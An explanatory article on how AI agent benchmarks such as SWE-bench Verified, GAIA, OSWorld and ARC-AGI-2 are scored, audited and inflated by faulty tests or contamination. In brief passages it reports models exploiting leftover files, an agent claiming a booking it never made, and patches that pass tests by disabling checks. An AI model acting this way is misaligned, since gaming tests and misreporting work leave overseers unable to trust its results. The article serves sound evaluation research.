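# SWE-bench, GAIA, OSWorld and ARC-AGI-2: what the main agent and coding benchmarks measure

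## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools and receiving the result before acting again. Developers run an agent on every task and publish the percentage it completes. That percentage is then used to describe the agent in product announcements, rankings and forecasts.

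In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix reported bugs in Python software. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching, reading files and calculating. In OSWorld, the agent operates a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard, and in ARC-AGI-2, a system must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. All four benchmarks produce a score through the same six stages: task, environment, harness, attempt, grader and average. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of capability, and errors can enter at each stage.

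### One task, from question to percentage

In one example from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), the **task** is a question with an attached Excel file that lists sales of menu items at a fast-food chain. The agent must work out how much the chain earned from food, excluding drinks, in US dollars to two decimal places. It does not see the reference answer, 89706.00.

The **environment** is where the agent's actions take effect. For this question it is little more than the uploaded file and a Python interpreter. Coding and desktop tasks need more. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research institute Epoch AI describes running the benchmark in a Linux container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) with no network access. OSWorld uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the test software can reset to a stored state. Each attempt should start in a clean environment.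 Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports internal tests in which the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts.

The **harness**, or scaffold, is the software that connects the model to the environment and gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. In the sales example, the model was GPT-4 in a mode that could run code, and the instructions told it to end with a final answer in a set template, using a number or as few words as possible. Epoch AI's harness for SWE-bench Verified provides a command line and file-editing tools, shows the model after each turn how much of its text budget remains, and stops runs that exceed the budget. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and Epoch AI's scores improved significantly when it upgraded its harness, environment and token limits in February 2026.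 Of the four benchmarks, only ARC-AGI-2 is run without an agent harness or tools. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind it, gives the model a task, and the model returns an answer grid.

An **attempt**, or trial, is one run at the task. In one attempt, GPT-4 wrote a few lines of code that loaded the spreadsheet, added up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, but not soda, and reported 89706.00.

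The **grader** is the procedure that turns the attempt into a mark. GAIA's grader compares the final answer with the reference answer and allows only small differences in format. It ignores the working, so an agent that did everything else correctly but included soda would get no marks. SWE-bench Verified runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether software behaves as it should. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. OSWorld's graders are scripts that inspect the machine afterwards, for instance to check whether a website's cookies are gone. Checking the final state matters because an agent's own report can be wrong. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

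The last step is to **average** the marks. GPT-4's answer earned a 1, and a wrong answer would have earned a 0. The score is the sum of the marks divided by the number of tasks, so each task is worth 0.6 percentage points in a set of 165 and 0.2 in a set of 500. Hard and easy tasks usually count equally.

### Full and partial credit

The average in the example is a binary score, the share of tasks completed in full. The alternative is a partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met. An agent that meets nine of ten checkpoints on every task has a partial score of 90% but a binary score of zero.

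Whether partial credit or a binary score is more informative depends on the work. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, reasoning that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. A binary score counts both as failures because the customer gets no refund in either case. OSWorld's graders can award a fraction between 0 and 1 for a partly achieved goal. In its tests of human solvers, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) counted a solution as fully correct only when the person solved every test grid in the task.

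### Several attempts at the same task

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved when the agent attempts each one once. Two other measures describe what happens over several attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, then

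- pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
- the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^k, is *p*^*k*.

For *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, the chance of four failures in a row is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so pass@4 is 93.75%. The chance of four successes in a row, pass^4, is also 6.25%. The same agent can therefore score very high or very low, depending on which measure its developer reports. Pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise the good attempt and discard the rest. Pass^k is more relevant when a customer gets a single attempt and expects it to work every time.

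These formulas hold for a single task, so putting a whole benchmark's average into them is a mistake. Two agents can have the same pass@1 but different pass@4 scores. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of solving every task has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 93.75%. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50% because further attempts don't change which tasks it solves.

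The standard score for ARC-AGI-2 is pass@2. ARC Prize (2025) said in its launch announcement that it allows two guesses because some puzzles are ambiguous enough to need them. People in its tests also had two guesses.

### Wrong verdicts, leaked answers and ceilings

A false negative is a correct solution that the grader marks as failed. Anthropic's guide gives an example from CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95% after staff fixed such faults, but they also loosened the harness, so the grader does not account for the whole difference.

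Dong and colleagues looked for such errors systematically in 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop use, including OSWorld. They had two language models and two groups of people judge what had gone wrong, and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were mistaken, either because the agent had done the task (10.7% of cases) or because the task itself was broken (4.7%). If agents had also done the task in 10.7% of recorded failures elsewhere, an agent with a score of 70% should have scored about 3 points higher. The estimate is rough because the judges often disagreed. The audit also left out recorded successes, so it doesn't show how often benchmarks produce false positives, where a failure is counted as a success.

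Contamination, which is any exposure of a model to a benchmark's tasks or answers during training or the test, raises scores. An agent with web access may find the answer online. In SWE-bench Verified, the answer can also be in the test environment, because a software project's stored history includes the gold patch, the change human developers originally made to fix the fault. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the date of the fault report.

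Benchmark makers also restrict who can see the tasks, because the contents of a public set may end up in training data. Only the organisers and a few trusted parties have access to a private set. Commercial models are hard to test on a private set, because testing them usually means sending the tasks to the developer's own servers. ARC Prize calls the tasks it uses in this way semi-private. It does not publish them, and it requires model providers to agree not to retain the data, but it concedes that some leakage is possible over time. For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues published all the questions but withheld the answers to 300 of them.

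A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum attainable score that it no longer distinguishes between systems. That maximum may be below 100%. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks contained errors; if no correct solution could pass any of those tasks, the maximum score would be 90 to 95%. Near the maximum, only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, and Anthropic warns that large gains in capability then produce small gains in score.

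People often compare a score with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the number. GAIA's 92% is the estimated success rate of the paid annotators who checked its questions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, reported 72.36% for computer science students who had not used the software before, and experienced users might well do better. For ARC-AGI-2, the baseline also depends on how it is calculated. ARC Prize's launch announcement gives 60% for the average member of its panel and 100% for the panel as a whole, because at least two people solved every task. Chollet and colleagues later reported that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when aggregated by task. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, used their paper to put the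 average on the semi-private tasks at 53% or lower. A claim that a system has passed "human level" on this benchmark could refer to any of these figures.

### How precise a score is

Even with a perfect grader and no leaks, a score depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks, in the way a pollster treats respondents. For a binary score *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is

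√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. A score of 80% on 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, and is uncertain by about ±3.5 points. A score of 75% on 165 tasks is uncertain by ±6.6 points, and 20.6% on 108 tasks by ±7.6.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. An agent that handles one project's code and conventions well will tend to do well on all the tasks from it, so the twentieth task from a project adds less information than the first. If tasks from one source always succeeded or failed together, each source would count as a single observation. Miller measured the effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found a true standard error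 of 1.34 points, where the simple formula gave 0.44. As a rough illustration, if SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects were equal in size and results within a project had a correlation of just 0.05, Miller's correction would widen the ±3.5 points to about ±6. The correction matters mainly when generalising to software beyond these 12 projects.

If two agents score near 80% on separate samples of 500 tasks, their scores must differ by about 5 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 95% level. If they attempt the same 500 tasks, some of the random variation cancels out because both agents face the same easy and hard tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the threshold falls to about 3.5 points. A lead of one or two points, which is enough for first place on a leaderboard, is not statistically significant in either case.

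A model's score also varies by chance from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeating each task reduces this error. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, two attempts per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four attempts cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remainder comes from the choice of tasks. Repetition is expensive, and many published scores are based on a single run. ARC Prize uses one run, and *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University that uses 165 of GAIA's public questions, lists one run for each of its 23 entries.

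### The four benchmarks as designed

The table's SWE-bench Verified row is based on Epoch AI. SWE-bench Verified is a vetted subset of the 2,294 tasks in the original *SWE-bench* (2023). The other rows are based on the papers by Mialon et al., Xie et al. and Chollet et al., and on ARC Prize's launch announcement. An "accessibility tree" is a structured text description of the elements on a screen.

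| Benchmark | Task | Number of tasks | What the system sees | Grader | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a reported fault in a Python project | 500, from 12 projects | The fault report and the project's code | Unit tests on the changed code | No human score; 93 developers vetted the tasks |
| GAIA | Answer a question that may need search, files and several steps | 466, with answers to 300 withheld | The question, sometimes with a file | Near-exact match with one reference answer | 92%, annotators who checked the questions |
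| OSWorld | Complete a job on a desktop computer | 369 | The instruction, with a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both | Script that checks the machine's final state | 72.36%, computer science students new to the software |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer a rule from example grids and apply it | 120 public, 120 semi-private and 120 private test tasks | Usually 2 to 5 solved examples and one or more test grids | Match with the correct output grid, two attempts | 60% for the average panel member; at least two people solved every task |

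## SWE-bench Verified: repairing bugs in Python projects

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix bugs in existing software. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released it in October 2023. Most coding tests at the time involved writing self-contained functions of a few lines. But fixing a real bug can mean finding one small mistake in a large body of code, where functions in different files depend on each other.

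### Building tasks from old repairs

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A developer who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. A well-run project keeps a record of each problem, its fix and often the tests that came with the fix.

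Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after the repair. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the repair and passed afterwards, and the software installed and ran without errors. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

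For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix, and must edit the files to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two sets of tests, and the edited code must pass all of them. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. The pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, passed both before and after.

This method saves the benchmark's makers from writing a grader for every task. It also lets an agent solve the problem in its own way, as long as the tests don't depend on details of the original repair. The median task among the 2,294 has 51 regression tests, but about 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the agent has fixed the reported problem.

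Finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The human-written repairs changed an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files.

### One bug, from report to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a short task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy simplifies many expressions as it reads them, which can change their structure. SymPy's documentation suggests the function `kernS` for cases where this is a problem. A user found that `kernS` crashed on one input and opened an issue titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment". The issue contained a few lines of code that passed the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function, along with the line that failed and the error message.

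The error means the function tried to use the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The user's example names the module the function comes from, so an agent can find the code, and it can run the example to reproduce the crash. The agent then has to work out how the function reaches the failing line without setting `kern`, change the code and run the example again. The issue doesn't state the correct output, but it is easy to infer, since `kernS` should return the expression the user typed.

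The agent sees neither the gold patch nor the tests that grade its work. In this task, the hidden test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. An agent that restructured the function differently from SymPy's developers would pass as long as its code produced this result and the regression tests still passed, but one that suppressed the error and returned nothing would fail. The reviewers who checked the task for OpenAI found the issue clear and judged that any valid solution would pass the test.

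Agents can write their own tests while they work, but changing the project's existing tests doesn't help them, because the grader uses the original versions. Epoch AI therefore tells models not to change those tests. If an agent renamed a function and updated the tests to match, the original tests would still call the function by its old name and fail, even if the agent's code was sound.

### Cutting the set to 500

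Many of the original tasks were less fair than the SymPy one. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user pointed out that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test required the function to give an exactly worded warning that the setting was out of date. The issue mentioned no warning, and the developers had settled on the wording in a discussion that the agent could not read, so it had almost no chance of passing.

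OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, and was concerned that tasks like this made the models look less capable than they were. Together with the SWE-bench team, it recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. They could also flag other major problems.

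OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both problems, and the review removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI accepted that this strict rule would also remove some sound tasks. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

### What the 500 tasks contain

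Most of the 500 tasks are small. The OpenAI reviewers estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, and *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a paper on a related benchmark that includes images, lists the results before and after the cut. The line counts in the table come from a review published by Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025), *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

| Estimated time to fix | Share of the 1,699 reviewed tasks | Share of the 500 selected tasks | Average lines changed by the human repair, in the 500 |
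|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% (3 tasks) | not given |

The share of tasks rated at more than an hour fell from 22% to 9% because of OpenAI's rules for removing flawed tasks, even though OpenAI included as many of these longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random. Of the 1,699 tasks, about 377 were rated at more than an hour, and only 45 of those (12%) reached the final set, whereas about 37% of the shorter tasks passed the review. Longer repairs probably involve more choices that the issue leaves open but the tests still check.

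The time estimates are rough, and they may be too low for people new to the code because they assumed some familiarity with it. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had engineers fix six of the tasks. Brand and Denain report that the four rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two rated at 1 to 4 hours each took between 2 and 3 hours. Six tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and it isn't clear how well the engineers knew the projects.

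About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Brand and Denain attribute the emphasis on small bugs to how the benchmark was built. Pull requests that resolve an issue and add a test tend to be small and isolated, and the reviewers then removed issues whose scope was unclear, including some that an engineer could have solved with more context.

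The tasks are also spread unevenly across the projects. Nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites. Together with SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn, it supplies over 80% of the tasks, while the five smallest projects supply about 8%. An agent that improved by 10 percentage points on Django alone would gain nearly 5 points overall, and an agent could fail every task from the five smallest projects and still score about 92%.

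Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were about 12 years old at the time of the review. One Django issue from 2019 concerns projects moving from Python 2 to Python 3. Real software work includes old code, but these issues and their solutions have been public for years, and AI developers commonly train models on public repositories.

Some issues suggest a fix. Other researchers have called this "solution leak" and argued that it makes the benchmark unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain disagree because many open-source projects ask users to propose a fix when they report a bug. Such hints are realistic for open-source projects, but an agent that does well with them may do worse on reports that describe only a symptom.

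### From 2% to 97%

In the first published result, from October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the original 2,294 tasks. Jimenez and colleagues gave the model the issue and some files chosen by a keyword search. It was not working as an agent and had to write its repair without running any code. The search often missed the right files, but even when the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human developers had edited, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of tasks. In the keyword-search test, 57% of its patches could not be applied to the code.

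By early August 2024, the best agents were solving 20% of the original tasks. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, an open-source harness. The same model had scored 16% on the original set, so the doubling came from the change of tasks. A larger share of easy tasks in the new set may explain part of the increase, but not all of it, because the average score also rose among tasks with the same time estimate. OpenAI said it would expect this if the review had removed impossible tasks rather than difficult ones.

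Scores then climbed quickly. In June 2025, Brand and Denain cited 62.3% for Claude 3.7, or 70.2% with a custom harness. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists the 80.9% as a self-reported score for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, citing faulty tests and evidence that models had memorised some solutions.

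The slowdown did not last, and the highest published score is now 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5. The testing company Vals AI measured it and lists it on a results page dated 1 September 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Sol follow at 96.4% and 96.2%. The three models failed 15, 18 and 19 of the 500 tasks, and these results are too close to rank the models confidently. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

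Vals AI tested most models with the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a command line, so its results are easier to compare with each other than with developers' own figures. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 76.4% with this harness, 4.5 points below its developer's figure. The table shows six of the models tested this way. The overall scores include the three tasks rated at more than four hours, but the table doesn't list separate results for those tasks.

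| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 90% | 79% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

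The success rate rose most on the tasks rated at 1 to 4 hours, from 26% for GPT-5 to 90% for Claude Opus 5. Because there are only 42 of these tasks, they account for about a fifth of the difference between the two models' overall scores, while the 261 tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour account for more than half. For the best models, the time estimate no longer predicts failure well. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 45 tasks rated at more than an hour but failed 18 shorter ones.

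High scores have also become cheap. Vals AI paid an average of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93% at about 4 cents per task.

A score of 97% is above the maximum of 90 to 95% suggested by Epoch AI's estimate of how many tasks are faulty. Some of the suspect tasks may have been solvable, or the models may have learned details of the original repairs during training.

Published scores don't always cover all 500 tasks, because some tasks fail to run reliably on a tester's computers. Epoch AI uses 484. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but the full set for later releases. Leaving out 16 tasks, as Epoch AI does, could change a score by up to 3.2 percentage points. Epoch AI expects a much smaller effect, because models had solved 11 of those 16 tasks in at least one earlier run.

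### What a high score covers

Before any model had come close to 97%, Brand and Denain wrote that saturating the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. This is a substantial ability, because the agent has to find the fault in a large project using only a user's report, then fix it without breaking other features.

The evidence is weaker for projects that a model has not seen in training. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' results on issues from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models. This was some evidence that the models were not just recalling newer versions of the code. But those models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in either period, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that solve nearly all of them. The researchers also pointed out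 that they could keep adding issues from after a model's training date, but SWE-bench Verified has kept the same 500 tasks, all drawn from a collection made in 2023.

Other parts of software engineering hardly appear in the benchmark. The agent never has to decide what a product should do or design a system from scratch, and fewer than one task in ten involves adding a new feature. It rarely has to deal with a vague request, because the reviewers removed the issues they found unclear. When a request is vague, the agent can't ask for clarification as an engineer could.

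The tests also check what the code does, not how well it is written. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that passing tests was not enough to show that generated code was reliable. They found that models often fixed the exact problem without closely following the project's style, while human developers sometimes improved the surrounding code and prevented future faults. Maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

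Most professional engineers work on private code, which can differ from these 12 projects in size, language and familiarity. The main repository of the data company Snowflake has 63,000 non-test source files, mostly in Java and C++, according to Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*. That is about 20 times as many as the average SWE-bench project. Specific Labs, a commercial vendor, ran a small test on ten tasks from private company code, and the best system succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026).

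## What audits of SWE-bench Verified found

A score on SWE-bench Verified is too low if the tests reject correct repairs, and too high if they accept faulty ones or if the model learned the human repairs in training. Researchers have found evidence of all three problems but disagree about how common each is.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

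The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and enforced details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description didn't ask for. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had other faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. The task concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold, and asked for output such as `a : String`. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name, but the user never mentioned this function. If an agent fixes the diagrams but gives its own function another name, it fails the task because the test file stops with an import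 error before checking anything.

The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the task describes. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function looks for values of *x* for which *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, such as when *a* is 17² and *p* is 17. The developers' pull request resolved this issue and two others, and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The agent sees only this report, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported issue but failed the tests for the other two.

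### How many tasks are faulty

Brand and Denain had arrived at a much lower figure in June 2025, estimating that 5 to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best agents on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. Including tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%. The lower end of their range allows for more lenient judgements.

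OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it reviewed, which puts the faulty share of the 500-task benchmark at 16.4% or more. This is higher than Brand and Denain's estimate partly because OpenAI had more tasks under suspicion. At Brand and Denain's fault rate of 35%, the 138 tasks would have included about 48 faulty ones, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is close to the top of their range. The rest of the gap comes from the higher fault rate that OpenAI's engineers found, about 59%.

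OpenAI's larger team probably found a higher rate because it noticed faults that a smaller team would miss. A strict test can look reasonable until someone thinks of a valid solution that it would reject, and six engineers will think of more solutions than one or two engineers would. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. If the 40 tasks were a random sample of the 85, the true share of invalid tasks among the 85 was probably between 24% and 46%, well below 59.4%. Leniency doesn't explain it either, because Brand and Denain set out to judge strictly. They counted one task as invalid because the issue described a failure with negative hours but the tests also covered negative minutes.

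If no correct solution could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The best published score was below this when OpenAI reported its audit. Claude Opus 5 has since reached 97.0%, failing 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

Some of these tasks, which OpenAI had called "extremely difficult or impossible", were therefore passable. A capable model can sometimes guess what a strict test requires. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that reads type annotations, and an agent that improves more of `nthroot_mod` than the user requested might pass the wider tests too. But guesses like these would have had to work on four out of five faulty tasks to explain the score by themselves. The engineers may also have been too quick to call some tasks faulty, and the model may have remembered the original repairs. The score alone can't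 show how much each of these contributed.

### What models remember

OpenAI began to suspect contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them was django-14725, in which the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code might predate the change. It chose to add the parameter because hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. The parameter did arrive in Django 4.1, and the public release notes mention it. Knowledge of Django's later history therefore made up for the requirement missing from the issue.

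To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of each model. It could reword its questions, change the model's general instructions or write the first words of the model's answer. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge then checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

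OpenAI published one strong case for each model, and they are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It reproduced details of the task description and the developers' change to the username check, including the line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of the description. It produced the two lines that Django's developers had added to avoid an unnecessary database query. However, it put them too early, before the code that looks for a missing username in another field, so its version would have rejected some valid logins.
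- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The developers' repair consisted of deleting these lines, so they were already in the code that an agent sees when it attempts the task. GPT-5's question had also revealed the purpose of the change.

When a model reproduces a patch with the correct line numbers, that patch was almost certainly in its training data. This doesn't prove that the model needed to memorize the patch to solve the task. A good agent could probably have corrected the username check anyway. The test also provides little evidence about the effect on scores. GPT-5 had the answers and repeatedly prompted for them, which doesn't happen when an agent is fixing a bug, and OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce. A failed attempt to extract a patch doesn't show that a model is free of contamination, because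 the model may have memorized which file to edit without being able to reproduce the code.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much memorization affects performance. They first showed models each issue piece by piece, without the project's code, while human experts checked the responses for details that the models could not have read in the text. Every model gave such details for more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18%.

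The 65% is weaker evidence of memorisation than the 18%, because it includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it can sometimes work out from the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the correct file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

Next, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects without changing what the programs did. They renamed files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered parts of the code, rewrote the code near the bug and reworded the issue. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs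 of leakage, fell the most.

Most of the effect came from the new names, while rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points. Agents also had to search longer. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

Unfamiliar names could make code harder to follow even for a model that had never seen it. To test this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%. This favours memory as the explanation, but the model had solved only 19 of these tasks before the change. A drop as large in proportion as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been 4 or 5 tasks, which chance could have hidden. The four models also scored far below the current leaders, so the experiment can't show how much of a 97% score comes from memory.

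### Wrong repairs that pass

Developers write tests to check their own fix, and they can't anticipate every mistake an agent might make. The grader also runs only the test files the developers changed along with the fix, so an agent can break a feature tested in other files and still pass.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches from three agents, which had scored between 53.0% and 62.2%. On average, 7.8% of the agents' passing patches failed the full suite, which lowered their scores by 4.5 points. This is the most reliable estimate of the problem, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the human-written fixes passed them.

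The researchers then had a language model write tests to find cases where an agent's patch and the human fix behaved differently, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. In sympy-22714, SymPy wrongly rejected a point's real coordinates as imaginary when automatic simplification was off. The human developers corrected the check. The agent CodeStory passed the benchmark's tests with a patch that disabled the check whenever simplification was off, so SymPy would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

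A patch can behave differently and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and found 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the details where the patches differed. Counting only the clearly incorrect ones, they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which would have inflated the agents' scores by just over 6 points.

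Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to write new tests for the whole benchmark and found 26 tasks whose original tests were inadequate. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong. They also found that the program that reads the test results had misread some test names. After fixing that as well, they counted 169 wrong patches. The corrections changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard, but the top score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

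*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, found far more. It had a language model write deliberately faulty repairs that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

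The researchers also ran the UTBoost tests on the same patches, so the last three rows of the table differ only in the tests.

| Tests applied | Patches checked | Share rejected | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the projects' own tests (Wang et al.) | 877 | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| UTBoost | 11,041 | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 disputed tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
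| SWE-ABS, with those tasks' tests corrected | 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

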